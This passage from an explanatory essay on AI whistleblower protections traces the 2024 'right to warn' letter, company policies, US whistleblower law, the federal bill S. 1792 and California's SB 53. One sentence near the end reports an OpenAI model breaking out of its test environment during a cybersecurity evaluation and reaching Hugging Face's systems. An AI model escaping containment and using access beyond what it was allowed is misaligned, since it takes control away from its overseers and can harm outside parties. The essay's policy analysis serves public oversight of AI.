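Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival lab, disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues had included her in product launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew she might delay or stop a launch. Her reply shows that a critic can keep her colleagues' trust, but it doesn't fully answer Achiam, because she was describing objections made inside the company.

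The letter's conditions offer a better answer. Once a company had an adequate process, an employee who skipped it would lose the protection. The possibility of public disclosure would give companies a reason to build the process and take it seriously, which Mowshowitz understood to be the purpose. Achiam had a stronger point about June 2024. If no adequate process existed yet, as the signatories evidently believed, employees could go straight to the public, guided only by their own judgement of what they needed to reveal.

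A case from OpenAI shows why the signatories wanted somewhere else to take their concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher there, wrote a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against espionage. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. In a June 2024 interview, he said that he had received an official warning for doing so, and that when OpenAI later fired him, he was told the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed the confidential material first. More than a week after the interview, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI, but this is still only Aschenbrenner's account.

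Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate against someone who had published its secrets. He thought it highly reasonable to protect such a person from lawsuits and blacklisting, even if the company could still fire her. In an extreme case, he thought people should break the rules and accept the consequences, which he called "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". Nader thought people already faced something close to this in 1971, and he wanted the law to change so that speaking up would take less courage.

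### What the companies did

OpenAI made no new commitments in its first response. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April. Google declined to comment.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. The same month, five senators wrote to Altman that the public had to be able to trust OpenAI's "employment practices", among other things, and gave him until 13 August to answer questions about them (U.S. Senate, 2024).

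Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy on its website in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI found serious gaps in it: the protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce, and it is unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from the company's lawyers, HR department and executives.

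Even so, in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. That month's AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also scored companies out of ten on whether their non-disparagement and confidentiality terms leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic got 10 for stating that such terms cannot stop staff from doing so. OpenAI and Google got 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, though their contracts may include one.

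By then OpenAI and Anthropic had largely granted the letter's request about criticism, and OpenAI had granted part of the request for a reporting process. AIWI does not describe any company that has promised not to punish an employee who publishes confidential information as a last resort.

A dismissal at OpenAI in the same month showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept a promise not to retaliate. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, had opposed plans for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence. TechSpot, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination and that OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires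 Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* (2026), which drew on the same *Journal* reporting.

The timing alone cannot show which account is right. In Ernest Fitzgerald's case, it took a public hearing to show that the Air Force's stated reason was a pretext, and a company's published policy gives its staff nothing comparable.

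## From the 1972 proposals to AI whistleblower laws

When Nader called for a change in the law in 1971, most private workers were employed at will and had no legal protection if they warned the public about a danger. Congress and the states have since added some protections, first for government employees and then for one industry after another, reaching AI companies late.

### Government staff first, then one industry at a time

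The conference's clearest contribution to legislation was Senator Proxmire's draft Employee Rights and Accountability Act, the bill for federal employees that appears in the appendix to the 1972 book. Some of Nader's people also kept working on the subject, including Robert Vaughn's team, which, according to The Whistle, publicised whistleblowers' problems and promoted their protection.

The first major statute, the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, protects federal employees who report violations of law. It also protects those who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. Nader had also wanted people to be free to expose harmful but legal conduct. This similarity does not show that the drafters took the standard from him or Proxmire.

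The two adjectives limit employees to reporting dangers that are serious and more definite than a general worry. An inspector who reports cracks in a particular dam would qualify more easily than one who reports that the country's dams are getting old. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the courts have not required a looming catastrophe.

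Congress never passed a general whistleblower law for private employees. It legislated by sector, and in finance it acted only after disasters. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy company Enron and protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has since paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Some safety laws also protect employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

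The only documented link between these laws and the Mayflower meeting is Nader's later remark that such statutes followed it. Sarbanes-Oxley has a clearer link to AI whistleblower legislation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, co-wrote the act's original whistleblower provision and is now the chief sponsor of the main federal bill for AI whistleblowers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

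Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the size of the business.

They could report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about espionage was a warning of this kind.

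The bill protects whistleblowers who go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. It also protects reports inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone who seems to have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Nader wanted employees to report internally first, but the bill lets them choose. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as their belief is reasonable.

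Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to a federal court and ask for a jury. Ernest Fitzgerald waited more than three years for a ruling on his complaint against the Air Force. The bill's rules of proof come from the whistleblower law for aviation. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then have to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

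Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration first. OpenAI could therefore not have enforced its old exit agreements against someone who reported a danger to a regulator. It could probably still have enforced them against a former employee who criticised the company on a podcast, because the bill protects only reports to the government or within the company.

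### California's law and the other federal proposals

California acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower protections took effect on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

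The law has a special protection for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, which is the 1978 phrase with its adjectives reversed. But under SB 53 the danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

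- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees may report such a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. This channel resembles the anonymous process in the 2024 letter, but the letter's signatories also wanted reports to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

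In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with protections that Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical to those in S. 1792. Congress regards the defence bill as one it must pass, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote than S. 1792 did alone.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader proposal, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). Its whistleblower section follows S. 1792 closely on who may receive a report and how to seek relief. It also protects any disclosure that the federal employees' statute would protect, and so adopts that statute's substantial-and-specific-danger standard. Courts might have to work out how a provision written for civil servants applies to a company. DLA Piper's *Unpacking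 the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override several state laws on AI developers. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms.

None of the three federal proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the defence bill amendment as a proposal. The Great American AI Act was also still a draft that month. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Obernolte and Trahan had turned its part on audits and transparency into a separate bill in July. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

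The European Union's general whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, and the EU's AI Office runs a reporting channel specifically for AI.

### One warning under three standards

Suppose a large AI company in California is about to release a model. An engineer on its safety team finds that a person can direct the model to shut down hospital computers. She estimates that one such attack could kill twenty people and cost $100 million. The company adds filters that she thinks anyone could bypass. It makes no false statements, follows its published safety framework and breaks no law. She reports her test results to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

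| Standard | Does it protect her? | Who can rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of law (California's general whistleblower law) | No | Any employee, but not contractors |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | No | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Substantial and specific danger (S. 1792, if enacted) | Probably | Current and former employees and contractors |

California's general law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold described a similar case in which the company also misrepresents its safety results, and they doubted that even that employee would have legal recourse. SB 53 has since improved her position by making it illegal for a large developer to mislead people about whether it is following its own safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*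 explains that any employee may report such a violation, whether or not she works on safety.

SB 53's catastrophic-risk standard does not protect the engineer, for two separate reasons. Her estimates fall well below the thresholds, and a person directs the attack. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the standard excludes directed attacks of any size. If the model could attack hospitals on its own and kill sixty people in one incident, she would be protected because assessing such risks is her job, though a colleague in marketing with the same results probably would not be.

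Under S. 1792, she would not need to estimate deaths. Her test results concern a particular model and kind of attack, so the danger is specific as well as substantial. She would also have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and filters that anyone can get round would support that belief. Bullock and Arnold think a vaguer fear about what future models might do would probably not qualify.

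New York already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and LawAI says the state's law can cover serious harm to a single person. The engineer would therefore be better protected today if she worked in New York.

If she took her results to a newspaper instead, neither California's laws nor S. 1792 would protect her, because they cover only reports made to public authorities or inside the company.

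Sayidali and colleagues describe a real example of this kind of danger, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

### What the federal bill leaves out

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, support S. 1792 but want Congress to strengthen it. Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), objects first to the bill's wording about a failure to respond appropriately, which appears in no other federal whistleblower law. They warn that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, while the company could cite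 any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This may overstate the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Still, the wording would let a company's lawyers dispute a point that does not arise under the 1978 standard.

Another gap in the bill is that it doubles back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They think a court would probably restore vested shares, which are what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose. The law on unvested shares is unsettled, so a senior researcher could not know in advance how much she was risking.

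The bill would not cover some of the people best placed to spot a problem. Independent evaluation groups often test a lab's models before release under an unpaid agreement. Their researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the lab, so the bill would not stop the lab from punishing them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also want protection for workers on visas, who can lose their right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

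California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. The federal bill, S. 1792, would make a waiver unenforceable, but an employee who does not know this may keep quiet anyway. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede reports. They also want the federal bill to let a judge block retaliation while a case is going on, as SB 53 does.

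Their boldest proposal would protect someone who went to the press if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, or if the person reasonably believed that those channels would be futile or that the danger was serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. The proposal resembles the last-resort principle in the 2024 letter but improves on it by having a court, rather than the employee or the company, decide whether the conditions were met.

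Bullock and Arnold consider the narrower approach, protecting only reports to officials or inside the company, sensible. They warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. But under the narrower approach, an employee whose report an agency ignored would not be protected if they then went public.

### Whether SB 53 gives an illusion of protection

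Critics of SB 53 argue that it looks much stronger than it is. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited coverage to employees in safety roles. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the reasons. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that an employee now needs "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger is large enough to report.

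The complaint about who is covered is well founded, but the Public Press overstates its case when it says that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs. The statute protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities "pose" a danger, which exists before any harm it causes. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, but that definition mainly determines which employees are covered and which incidents a company must report to the state. It does not limit covered employees to reporting past harm.

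SB 53 also helps employees in some ways. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with securing an internal reporting channel and requiring companies to post workplace notices of employees' rights. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, though a court may have to decide.

LawAI is more worried about what happens after an employee makes a report. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can also sue, and a large award might deter a company more than the fine.

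Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. He thought that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly. SB 53 partly addresses the companies' concern by exempting covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing the reports. Contractors who reported to the same officials would pose much the same risk to secrets as employees, so the companies' concern does not fully explain why the legislature left contractors out.

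### How courts treated the earlier laws

Courts and enforcement agencies can weaken even a well-drafted statute. Vaughn found that American courts had consistently interpreted whistleblower laws in favour of employers, according to The Whistle. Judges ignored what Congress had intended, picked convenient precedents and added requirements that were not in the text. Congress repeatedly amended the law for federal employees, but judges found new ways to narrow it. The Office of Special Counsel, which was supposed to protect those employees, was underfunded, and most of its heads sympathised more with employers.

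Private-sector employees had similar trouble. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, Gitau and colleagues report, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress corrected this in 2010. The Supreme Court sided with employees in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), extending the law to those who work for a public company's contractors. Given this record, an AI whistleblower's case is most likely to fail on undefined terms such as "appropriately respond" and "responsible for assessing."

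Vaughn also thought the statutes had changed how people argued about whistleblowing. Before them, whistleblowers defended themselves by appealing to free speech, the public good and their professional codes, which anyone could understand. Afterwards, lawyers argued about how to interpret the text, and courts could lose sight of the values behind it. SB 53 leaves room for the same kind of argument. LawAI notes that a danger expected to kill 49 people appears not to count, and that hundreds of deaths may not count either if they come from separate incidents. A researcher deciding whether to speak would have to consider those limits as well as what she owes the public.
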